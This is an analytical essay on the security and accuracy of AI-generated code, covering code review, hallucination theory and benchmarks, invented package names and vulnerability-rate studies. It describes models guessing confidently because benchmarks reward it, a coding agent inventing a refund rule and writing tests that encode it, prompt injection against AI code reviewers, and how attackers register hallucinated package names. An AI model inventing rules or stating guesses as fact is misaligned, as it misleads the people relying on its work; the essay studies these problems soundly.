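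SRLabs thinks the risk is greatest in the rules that govern logins, permissions, approvals and payments. Suppose the kitchenware shop's coding agent rewrites the refund code. It compiles and the tests pass. A reviewer notices that a customer who returns two pans separately gets the delivery charge back twice, but can't tell whether this is a mistake, because no person decided what the rule should be. The reviewer has to work out what the code is meant to do before judging whether it is safe. For such changes, SRLabs recommends writing down the intended rule, adding at least one test of something that must not happen, and finding a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on a tool's output.

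SRLabs says explicitly that the problem is not that AI makes code worse. Two teams using the same model should therefore get very different results if only one of them understands what it releases, and a safer model would reduce the problem without eliminating it. This view would be hard to defend if teams began releasing several times as much code without adding reviewers and had no more failures than before. Flaws in released software are poor evidence for it, because every such flaw is one that somebody failed to catch, and that was just as true in 1996.

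In *What Is Code Review For?*, the programmer Glyph disputes the idea that more reviewing would help. Glyph argues that code review is a social process for sharing knowledge among colleagues, not for catching bugs, and that this process doesn't benefit a model. In Glyph's view, anyone who must review a model's code should strengthen the automated checks so that they catch the agent's mistakes next time without a human reviewer.

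### Machines will check machines

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a system that detects and repairs vulnerabilities automatically. It cites human over-trust as part of the problem, since developers tend to believe generated code and skip critical review. Automated checks are not subject to fatigue or misplaced trust, so running them on every change removes the need for constant vigilance.

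The optimistic argument depends on both finding and repairing flaws becoming easy. Wysopal thinks repair is easier. Once a scanner has located the faulty line, a model usually needs to read only the surrounding function, whereas finding the flaw may involve hundreds of thousands of lines. In 2025 he still considered static analysis better than language models at finding flaws, and Veracode's repair tool uses the model only for repair. Anthropic's work with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that models can now do much of the finding too. Anthropic earns money both from models that write code and from Claude Code Security, a tool that reviews it.

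Some researchers want to add formal verification. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) describes Astrogator, a system by Councilman and colleagues. The user confirms a precise but readable statement of what the program should do, and Astrogator compares it with a mathematical model of what the generated code does.

Benjamin Livshits, of Imperial College London, nevertheless thinks most current efforts are "fighting fire with fire". The most important flaws often appear only under a long chain of unusual conditions, and a large program has too many possible paths for any checker to explore them all. A defender has to spread limited resources over all of them, while an attacker can work on one target indefinitely. When an automated checker finds nothing, it may not have reached the flaw. Next year's models may also find flaws in code that withstands this year's.

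Livshits thinks proof only partly avoids the problem, because a developer still has to confirm the statement of intent and settle the cases the system can't decide. Developers who are used to accepting every change will probably accept these too. He would rather stop the model from producing unsafe code by applying hard rules during generation, such as a requirement that the program clean any text before putting it on a web page. Such rules are difficult to apply to models that write one token at a time, since a half-written program that hasn't yet cleaned the text may still do so later. He therefore has more hope for diffusion models, which produce a whole program together. He accepts that machines should enforce security, but rejects checkers that work by probability.

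Other critics doubt the tools now on sale. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, warns against presuming that AI can repair everything. It quotes researchers at the password company 1Password, who argue that judging a patch for a complex flaw can take as much understanding as writing one. The security firm Trail of Bits disputes how they tested this. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that an AI reviewer is itself open to prompt injection, so a hostile program could contain text meant to mislead it.

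If the fourth view is correct, the time between finding a flaw and releasing a fix should shrink, and new software should contain fewer exploitable flaws even as the amount of code grows. The number of known flaws could still rise sharply for a while as tools uncover old ones. Veracode's *AI Coding Tools Are Creating a Security Gap We Must Close Immediately* quotes Wysopal saying that years of hidden debt are coming to light in months. Evidence against the view would include fixes falling further and further behind, or automated patches regularly blocking the reported attack but leaving the underlying flaw in place.

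### Where the views part

Five disagreements do most of the work:

- **Do hallucinations cause lasting harm?** Willison thinks that in code they rarely survive the first run. His argument does not cover false answers to customers, and it is weakest for invented packages.
- **How often is generated code vulnerable?** Veracode measures tasks in which a flaw is possible. A sceptic wants the rate in ordinary software, after the usual checks.
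- **Do newer models do better?** Wysopal expects little progress until companies train for security, and his colleague expects models never to be reliable. Willison's growing trust in newer models rests on whether their code works, which is a different matter.
- **Do people do better?** Ptacek's defence needs the answer to be no. Wysopal's argument from speed works even if people and models are equally careless.
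- **Can review or automation close the gap?** SRLabs relies on people who understand the code, the builders of automatic checkers rely on tools, and Livshits would put hard limits on what a model can write.

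## How much harm hallucinations do

The harm from a hallucination depends largely on whether someone notices it before acting on it. A developer who runs generated code will often find an invented function within seconds, but a customer who reads an invented return policy cannot test it that way. Both errors stem from how companies train and score language models.

### Why models make things up

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would lead a model to produce false statements even if every sentence in the text were true. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

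Their proof starts from the idea that writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Imagine a list in which half the statements are true and half are plausible but false. A language model can sort this list if we accept each statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability and reject the rest. The proof relates the model's errors when it writes to its errors when it sorts:

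```
error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ
```

V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of plausible false ones, which is only 1/364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. If somebody's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can only guess whether a given date is true. It is wrong about half the time, so its error rate when it writes a date itself is close to 100%.

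Models rarely make spelling and grammar mistakes because these follow patterns that a model can learn. For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues derive that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, at least about 20% of the model's answers about birthdays should be wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong because the training text repeats it so often. The rule builds on an estimate by Alan Turing, in which a sample that contains more items only once has probably missed more items altogether.

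The same reasoning probably applies to code. Thousands of published programs call the main functions of a popular database library, but a rare option in a small library may appear only in that library's documentation, so a model is more likely to get the option wrong.

Rarity doesn't explain every hallucination, though. Models have often invented references, even though many web pages tend to mention the same article or book. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

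### When guessing pays

After pretraining, companies train models further to make them useful and truthful, which removes many false statements. Kalai's team attributes those that remain largely to the tests companies use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

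Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model answers 60 correctly, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 30% chance of being right. If it guesses on those 40, it gets 12 right and 28 wrong on average, for a total score of 72. If it answers "I don't know" to all 40, it scores 60 and states nothing false, but a leaderboard would rank it below a model that guesses.

If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser's score falls to 72 − 28 = 44, while the honest model's score stays at 60.

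A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average, where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. Guessing scores higher on average than declining to answer only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above this chance of being right | Average gain from a guess with a 30% chance | Average gain from a guess with an 80% chance |
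|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine, SWE-bench, checks whether a model's fix to real software passes that software's tests. A coding agent that responds that it can't find the bug gets the same zero as one that submits a broken fix.

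The effect also appears in real scores. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing tests but stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess or decline. They acknowledge that real users rarely state such a penalty. A customer asking a shop's AI assistant about a blender, for example, won't specify how bad a wrong answer would be, so the shop has to decide how cautious the assistant should be.

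### Scoring or architecture

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reply that better scoring would only treat a symptom. They blame the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. In their view, it learns which words go together but has no contact with the things the words describe. It must always produce a next token, so it never really chooses between answering and declining. Its probabilities reflect how well a phrase fits the patterns in its training text, not how likely the phrase is to be true.

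They conclude that only an outside check can eliminate hallucination. Their system, the Licensing Oracle, compares each claim with a structured store of facts and makes the application decline to answer if the claim fails the check. They report that it prevented all false answers in their experiments.

This argument is too strong. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, a model can learn when to produce it, and the model's behaviour can reveal which answers are likely to be wrong. In an experiment described below, Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every question twice and withheld answers when the two disagreed. By their figures, roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the withheld answers were wrong, against 28% to 47% of all answers. Training can use such signals too. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found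 that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Ackermann and Emanuilov make a good point about outside checks. Where a reliable record exists, such as the kitchenware shop's written return policy, consulting it is better than relying on the model's own uncertainty. But many questions have no such record.

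*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position that fits this evidence better than either extreme. It argues that basic limits and imperfect data guarantee some hallucination, and that scoring makes it worse, both through benchmarks and through training rewards that favour long, confident answers. AI companies choose those rewards themselves, so they can't blame the problem entirely on benchmarks made by others.

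### Wrong answers in running applications

Measured rates of factual error range from under 1% to about 60%, mainly because the questions differ so much. A model can be very reliable on well-documented subjects and still generate false details about an obscure court case.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall in business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or only partly answered. A model that refused every question would therefore have a rate of zero. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4% of the questions it didn't get right rather than 4% of all questions.

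The published accuracies, hallucination rates and net scores are enough to calculate how often two leading models are wrong. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The figures in the table are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
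| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

Fable has the highest accuracy of any model in the test. Gemini gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers as Fable because it declines to answer far more often. A company that wants a research assistant whose answers an expert will check might reasonably prefer Fable, but Gemini is safer for a shop whose customers will believe whatever they read.

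Models have improved quickly on this test. When it launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The best score is now 54, even though the company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores.

Even easy questions are a problem if an application answers them thousands of times. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. The best model, from one of Google's competitors, scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). A shop that tried its assistant once on each common question could miss an error that only some customers would see.

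*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) is a much harder test. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with an emphasis on details that few web pages mention. A second model then asked follow-up questions, as a curious user might. Except in programming, the tested model had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge read the sources in full. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, which was the lowest rate of any model tested.

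These rates are alarming, but they come from deliberately difficult questions and from models that newer ones have surpassed. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The finding that errors became more common later in a conversation is probably more durable, because it has an obvious cause. Once the shop's assistant has told a customer that she has sixty days, it generates its next reply from text that includes the false promise.

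### Retrieval, citations and declining

Retrieval, where the application gives the model relevant documents, greatly reduces hallucinations. Web search halved Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in *HalluHard*. With browsing enabled, GPT-5 and some other OpenAI models had rates from under 1% to about 6% in OpenAI's own tests of long factual answers. Those tests mostly cover subjects with plenty of documentation, so they resemble questions about a popular product more than questions about an unusual legal dispute.

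A model can still invent something that its documents don't contain. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* gave models very long documents and asked 204 questions about figures that weren't in them. In the August 2026 results, Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, never invented an answer. GPT-5.5 avoided doing so in 98.1% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in only 81.4%. In the shop, the equivalent would be a question about returning a gift when the policy doesn't mention gifts. Retrieval supplies the policy, but the assistant still has to detect that the answer is missing.

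Citations help only if a person or program checks them against the claim. Fan and colleagues found that models often cited a real and suitable source for details it did not contain. One answer correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the test covered time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper stresses that the test's answers should not change over time. A program that checked only whether the paper exists would have missed this error. The shop could show the customer the relevant passage of the policy beside the answer, so she could see "fourteen days" for herself.

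Declining to answer some questions reduces errors but also loses some correct answers. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version of this on SimpleQA. A model answered each question twice and compared its answers, and the system declined if they were inconsistent. The table shows the share of all questions answered correctly and wrongly. The wrong share is calculated from the published scores.

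| Model | Correct, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Correct, after comparison | Wrong, after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the comparison removed 19 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 10 right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That is surely true for most customer-support questions, since the customer can ask an employee instead. But the method needs three model responses instead of one, and it can't catch a mistake the model makes the same way both times, which is presumably why 9% of the answers were still wrong.

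A refund tool that checks each request against the policy in ordinary code limits the damage from hallucination as well as from prompt injection. The assistant might still tell a customer the wrong date, but it could not issue a refund based on that date.

### Errors in code that nobody notices

Willison's claim that hallucinations are the least dangerous mistakes in generated code depends on running the code to expose them. The claim holds for many invented functions, but only if the faulty line runs before release and causes an error.

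Fan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of code hallucination:

- **Installation:** a command to install a package, or a version of one, that does not exist.
- **Import:** a line that loads a nonexistent package, or a nonexistent part of a real one.
- **Function call:** a call to a function that does not exist, or a real function with an argument it doesn't accept.

One example reads a file with `pandas.read_jsonl`. The name sounds right, but pandas, a popular Python library for handling data, has no such function. Another example uses Python's standard function for reading JSON, a common data format, but adds an invented option to ignore comments. In both cases, Python stops with an error.

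If the invented function handles refunds to expired cards, though, the line that calls it may not run until a customer's card has expired. Compilers for some languages check every call before the program starts, but Python and JavaScript generally don't, so an error in rarely used code can easily get past a quick test.

Some invented arguments cause no error. Suppose the shop's agent writes JavaScript that sends order confirmations, and sets an option named `retries` so that the mail library will try again after a failure. The library's real option is `maxAttempts`. Many JavaScript libraries ignore unknown options, so the emails go out normally until the mail server first goes down, and then some customers get no confirmation. This is a hallucination even by Willison's narrow definition, and running the code once doesn't reveal it.

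Outdated knowledge can have worse effects. Suppose the shop's payment service once took amounts in pounds and now takes them in pence. Old examples in the training text still use pounds, so the agent writes code that charges 40 pence for a £40 pan. Because the function exists and the payment succeeds, the shop may not notice the mistake until its accounts don't balance.

Mistaken business logic is even harder to detect. The agent might make returns free on orders over £50 because many shops do, although nobody at this shop decided that. If the same agent writes the tests, they may contain the same assumption and pass. Fan and colleagues distinguish faulty reasoning from hallucination, so not every mistake in business logic counts as hallucination. But a rule that the agent invented and treated as the shop's own is much like the false sixty-day promise.

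| Error in generated code | How it usually comes to light | Does Willison's claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented function | An error when the line runs | Yes, if the line runs before release |
| Invented argument | An error, or no sign at all if the library ignores it | Only if there is an error |
| Outdated use of a real function | Often through wrong results | No |
| Invented business rule | Someone who knows the real rule reads the code or sees its effects | No |
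| Invented package, name unclaimed | The installation fails | Yes |
| Invented package, name claimed by an attacker | The installation succeeds, and the code may appear to work | No |

Tests for code hallucination mostly look for names and arguments that don't exist, because a program can check for those. The categories in *HalluHard* would not include the pounds-and-pence error. The rates from such tests therefore mainly reflect the errors that are easiest to find, and are a poor guide to how often models misuse real functions.

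### Invented packages

Security specialists call the exploitation of package names that models invent "slopsquatting". An attacker can collect these names by asking models ordinary programming questions, then publish malicious code under one of them and wait for a developer to install it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript, and that neither reviews first-time uploads.

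The best-known measurement is *We have a package for you!*, a 2025 paper by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 generate 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names, and 81% of these names were each generated by only one model.

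These rates are out of date. In April 2026, Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models, which produced 199,840 answers, and checked the package names against the live registries in November.

| Model | Invented share of packages named | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
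| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, did about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap of 2024 had disappeared at this level. But the commercial models had hardly improved since the older study, where the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had already reached 3.59%. GPT-5.4-mini's low share of affected answers is less impressive than it looks, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

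The comparison between the two studies is imperfect. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted correct import lines as hallucinations when a Python package and its module had different names. Programmers install `PyYAML`, for example, but import `yaml`. If the 2024 figures contain the same mistake, the true rates were lower then too, and commercial models may not have improved. The models Churilov tested may also have seen the published prompts in training, which would make them look better than they are. Churilov's paper doesn't cover newer models such as Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.1.

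The rate of invented package names varies considerably with the prompts. Questions taken from Stack Overflow led to invented names in about 2% to 3% of package mentions, and questions written by a language model in about 5%. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a developer's own computer. The models invented packages in 0% to 10% of cases on routine tasks, and in 40% to 73% on prompts designed to elicit invented names.

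An attacker benefits most from invented package names that recur. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented. They make up less than 5% of the study's 2,282 distinct invented names but, by its figures, about 42% of all mentions of invented packages. More than half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by a single character. An outsider couldn't register all of them, because some belong to reserved groups of names and PyPI blocks others. Still, a malicious package under one available name could reach users of four AI companies' models.

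There is much less evidence of actual attacks. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. One of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers may have registered some to keep attackers from taking the names. If the registered names appear in answers no more often than the rest, only about three answers in 10,000 named a package that somebody later registered. That is a small risk for one developer, but a large company's agents could easily write 10,000 answers in a day.

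Churilov's list of the 104 names that all five models invent was meant only for the registries and a security company, but it was mistakenly left public online for six months. Someone registered one of the names, about the same proportion as among the unpublished names. This is weak evidence that publishing the list didn't encourage registrations, because the study couldn't have detected an increase unless the rate had reached around 10%.

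At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had hosted malware, which the registries have since removed. This is stronger evidence that attackers use such names, but it doesn't show that they got the idea from a language model. Attackers were registering misspelled versions of popular package names long before models wrote code.

Willison's claim therefore holds for nearly every invented package name, because the installation fails and the developer loses a minute. It is very wrong in the rare case where an attacker owns the name, because no error message warns the developer and the damage can extend to every password on the computer.

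Looking up a package before installing it prevents the common failure, in which the package doesn't exist. Raj and Sahu use a program that checks whether the name exists on PyPI, and a coding agent with web access can do the same. Churilov left such agents out of the study and noted that retrieval could eliminate their hallucinated packages. The study's rates therefore probably overstate how often a modern agent's finished code names a nonexistent package.

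However, an existence check can't catch a malicious package, the case that matters for security, because that package exists too. Raj and Sahu therefore add a second check, which looks for suspicious features in the package's name and registry record. They trained a machine-learning classifier for this, but a hand-written rule with two features did just as well. A stricter option is for a company to let its agents install only packages from an approved list, if it is willing to have a person examine each new package.

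## How often generated code fails short security tests

Most published figures on insecure generated code come from tests in which researchers ask a model for a short piece of code that a programmer could write safely or unsafely, typically something like a search page for a kitchenware shop. The researchers don't mention security in the request, and they check the resulting code for flaws.

In short security tests, the share of vulnerable answers has ranged from 27% for the best models of October 2026 to 90% for several older tools. These figures are not directly comparable because they depend on which flaws the tasks tend to produce, what the researchers count as a flaw, and who or what identifies the flaws.

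### The Copilot test of 2021

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested GitHub Copilot, then a new tool that suggested how to continue a half-written program. They used 89 scenarios covering 18 kinds of flaw, and about 40% of Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable. Many later researchers copied this test.

Pearce's team based the scenarios on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of flaw, so the figure doesn't measure how much of Copilot's code was insecure overall. It also describes an older Copilot, which ran on a model from the GPT-3 generation. Other researchers have since rewritten the scenarios as plain-English prompts, which they still use to test newer models.

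Pearce and colleagues had no doubt that tools like Copilot would make developers more productive. They advised developers to stay "awake" while using Copilot and to pair it with security tools.

### Veracode's 80 tasks

Veracode has repeated the same test since July 2025, which makes its results more useful for measuring change. The test covers four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four flaws: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection and weak cryptography. It has five tasks for each pair of language and flaw, or 80 in all. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment describing what it should do. Veracode then uses its own static analysis product to check the code for the flaw.

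The security pass rate is the share of tasks in which the scanner finds no security flaw. Veracode also records whether the code compiles, and nearly all of it now does, but it does not record whether the function works as intended. A function that fails to log anything would presumably pass the log injection test.

On average, models passed 55% of the tasks in 2025, 56% in July 2026 and 62% in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest pass rate in October, at 73%.

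Veracode (2026) called the 73% a record, but by the company's own figures the previous high was 72%, not 68% as it stated. GPT-5 Mini scored 72% in October 2025, which Veracode (2025) called the highest result to date, and Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) also gives 72% as the previous year's top score. The 68% was the best result of July 2026. Each task is worth 1.25 percentage points, so the gap between 72% and 73% is less than one task.

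Eighty tasks are too few to rank models closely anyway. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of a model's score *p* is:

```
√( p × (1 − p) / 80 )
```

For a score of 62% on 80 tasks, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 80), or about 5 percentage points. The 95% range extends about twice as far in each direction, so a model that scored 62% might pass from 51% to 73% of such tasks in the long run. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise because both attempt the same tasks, but the difference between 68% and 73% is still only four tasks.

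### Easy flaws and hard flaws

Pass rates vary much more between types of flaw than between models. The spring figures below come from Veracode, the July figures from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), and the October figures from *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), a blogger's detailed analysis of the results.

| Flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
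|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

Veracode's choice of flaws therefore largely determines its average. The October pass rates would have averaged about 86% if Veracode had tested only cryptography and SQL injection, and about 15% if it had tested only the other two flaws. The choice of languages also affects the average. Models passed 31% of the Java tasks in October, compared with 57% to 64% in the other three languages. Veracode and Wysopal both suspect that old Java code in the training data is the cause.

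The four October rates average 50%, but the overall rate is 62%. Vonk noticed this mismatch and couldn't explain it, but suggests that Veracode may weight the flaws differently or use more tasks for some than for others. However, in the design Veracode described in spring, each flaw has 20 tasks, so the average of the four rates should equal the overall rate. The earlier results also had a gap. The four rates averaged 49% in both spring and July, while the overall rates were 55% and 56%.

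If the October test used the same 80 tasks, the pass rates by flaw can't describe the same models as the 62% average. A model that scores 62% passes about 50 tasks. Only 40 of the tasks test cryptography or SQL injection, so the model must pass at least 10 of the other 40, or 25%. Those 40 test cross-site scripting and log injection, for which the published pass rates average only 15%.

Veracode probably calculates the headline figure from only the newest models, but includes older models in the rates for each flaw. Vonk found that the 18 scores on the October leaderboard average 62.1%, which matches the headline. The July figures also fit this explanation. Veracode reported an average of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose models. Every model belongs to one of these groups, so an average across both would fall between 51% and 52%. The overall average of 56% must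 therefore come from a different set of models.

If Veracode pools results from all the models it has tested, much of any recent progress won't show in the table. By spring 2026, it had tested more than 150 models. If 18 new models joined a pool of 160, they would have to pass about 45% of the cross-site scripting tasks to raise the pooled rate from 15% to 18%. Rounding makes this estimate very rough, and Veracode hasn't confirmed that it pools the results. But Vonk's conclusion that nearly all of the gain is in cross-site scripting, with flat pass rates for the other three flaws, is less certain than the table suggests.

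The leading models must also be much better at the hard flaws than the table suggests. A model that scores 73% passes about 58 tasks. Even if it passed every SQL injection and cryptography task, it would still need to pass 18 of the 40 harder tasks, or 45%.

### Why log injection is hard to avoid

A model can prevent SQL injection by using a parameterised query every time. The query is safe whether the text comes from a customer, an employee or the program itself, so the model doesn't need to identify the source. Cross-site scripting often has a similarly simple solution. In JavaScript, a program can put text on a page through `textContent`, which displays it as plain text, instead of `innerHTML`, which lets the browser interpret it as code. Many modern frameworks make text harmless by default. A model trained on enough recent code will often produce the safe version without tracing where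 the text came from.

Logging usually has no equivalent safe function. Suppose the shop's login page passes a visitor's name to a function that checks the password, which passes it to another function that records failures:

```
def record_failure(name):
    log.warning("Failed login: " + name)
```

These two lines don't show that an untrusted user typed the name. To recognize the risk, the model has to trace the name back through the program to the login form and check whether any step removed line breaks. Veracode thinks current models are bad at this and notes that people find it difficult too. Wysopal therefore doubts that better results on cross-site scripting show that models have learned to follow data through a program.

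Vonk's own website, which Claude Code built, shows how much the security of a piece of code depends on the rest of the program. Its waiting list is safe from log injection because the code logs only error messages, never the visitor's email address, and a separate check rejects addresses that contain line breaks. Vonk could be sure of this only after tracing an address through the program from start to finish.

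Difficulty tracing data is probably only part of the explanation. A programmer could prevent this attack without any tracing by removing line breaks from everything the application logs, just as careful programmers use parameterised queries everywhere. But few programmers remove line breaks from logs, so models have few examples to learn from. If the lack of examples is the main problem, training on better ones could fix it without improving models' ability to trace data.

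### Looking for inputs that break the code

A static analyser flags code that looks dangerous, but it can be wrong. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) looked for stronger evidence, a specific input that makes the code fail. They judged the code with COBALT, a tool made by Cobalt AI, the company they founded.

They wrote 500 prompts, 100 for each of five kinds of flaw, and gave them to seven models, which produced 3,500 programs. One prompt asks for a function in the language C that reads *n* whole numbers and returns them as a list. All seven models tended to reserve the memory like this:

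```
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes four bytes, so the program multiplies *n* by four. But 32-bit arithmetic can only count up to 4,294,967,295 and then starts again from zero. If *n* is 1,073,741,825, the program needs 4,294,967,300 bytes, but the calculation gives 4. The program then reserves space for one number and writes more than a billion, overwriting whatever else is in memory. An attacker who can choose *n* may be able to crash the program or take control of it.

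COBALT first searches the code for suspicious patterns like this one. It then translates the arithmetic into a formula for Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical conditions. Here the condition is that *n* × 4 comes out smaller than *n*. If such a value exists, Z3 returns it as proof that the calculation can fail.

COBALT reported at least one flaw in 55.8% of the programs. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The solver found a failing input for 1,055 programs, about 30% of the total. The other findings rest on pattern matching alone, so they are no more certain than an ordinary scanner's.

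| Kind of flaw | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | 87% |
| Memory allocation | 67% |
| Handling of outside input, including SQL injection | 56% |
| Passwords and logins | 44% |
| Cryptography | 25% |

These rates average to the overall 55.8% because each group has the same number of prompts. Without the integer arithmetic prompts, the average would have been 48%. Integer overflow also matters little to the shop, whose programmers work in Python and JavaScript, where whole numbers don't wrap round in ordinary use.

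Z3 proves that some value of *n* breaks the calculation, but not that an attacker can supply that value. The proof also assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On most current computers, C calculates memory sizes with 64 bits, so the sum above doesn't wrap round and some of the proven flaws would probably do no harm.

Blain and Noiseux also tried to exploit seven of the flaws, and six attempts succeeded. Four caused memory errors, such as writing past the end of reserved memory. The fifth recovered a six-letter password from its scrambled form almost instantly, using a precomputed list. The sixth was an SQL injection that retrieved every record in a test database, including an invented credit card number. The seventh used an archive with file names that pointed outside the intended folder, and it failed because Python 3.12 blocked the unpacking.

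These attacks show that some of the flaws are real. Blain and Noiseux chose the seven themselves, though, so six out of seven is not an estimate of how many flaws are exploitable. They also tested mostly older or cheaper models. They expect more capable ones to fail in similar ways, but leave that test for later.

### What counts as a flaw

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026), a study from Carleton University in Canada, reports the highest rates of flawed code. The researchers gave 81 Python prompts derived from Pearce's scenarios to seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and IBM's watsonx. Amazon CodeWhisperer did best, but 73% of its answers contained at least one flaw. For the other six tools, the share was between 85% and 90%.

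This is about twice the rate Pearce and colleagues reported for the original Copilot, but it doesn't show that models got worse. Morkonda and colleagues searched every answer for 12 kinds of flaw, not just the one its prompt was meant to provoke, and a broader search finds more flaws in the same code.

Many of the flaws in the study are easy to fix. Of the 995 flaws, 381 involved exposing sensitive information, and in 69% of those cases the code had left a web application's debug mode on. Debug mode helps developers working on their own computers by showing detailed errors and letting them run code from the browser, but it is dangerous on a public website. This setting accounts for about a quarter of all the flaws, though CodeWhisperer never switched it on.

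Other flaws were clearly dangerous. One prompt asked for a function that checks whether a web address responds. Watsonx wrote seven lines that put the address directly into a system command, so an attacker could add a second command and the computer would run it. CodeWhisperer wrote 43 lines that checked the address first. Some tools added a comment warning that their code was insecure, but the warning helps only if the developer reads it.

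GitHub's scanner CodeQL found no examples of six of the 12 kinds of flaw, so Morkonda and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for those. The model produced 436 of the 995 findings, including some about its own code. The researchers told it to report only high-confidence flaws and checked the findings by hand, but acknowledge that errors may remain.

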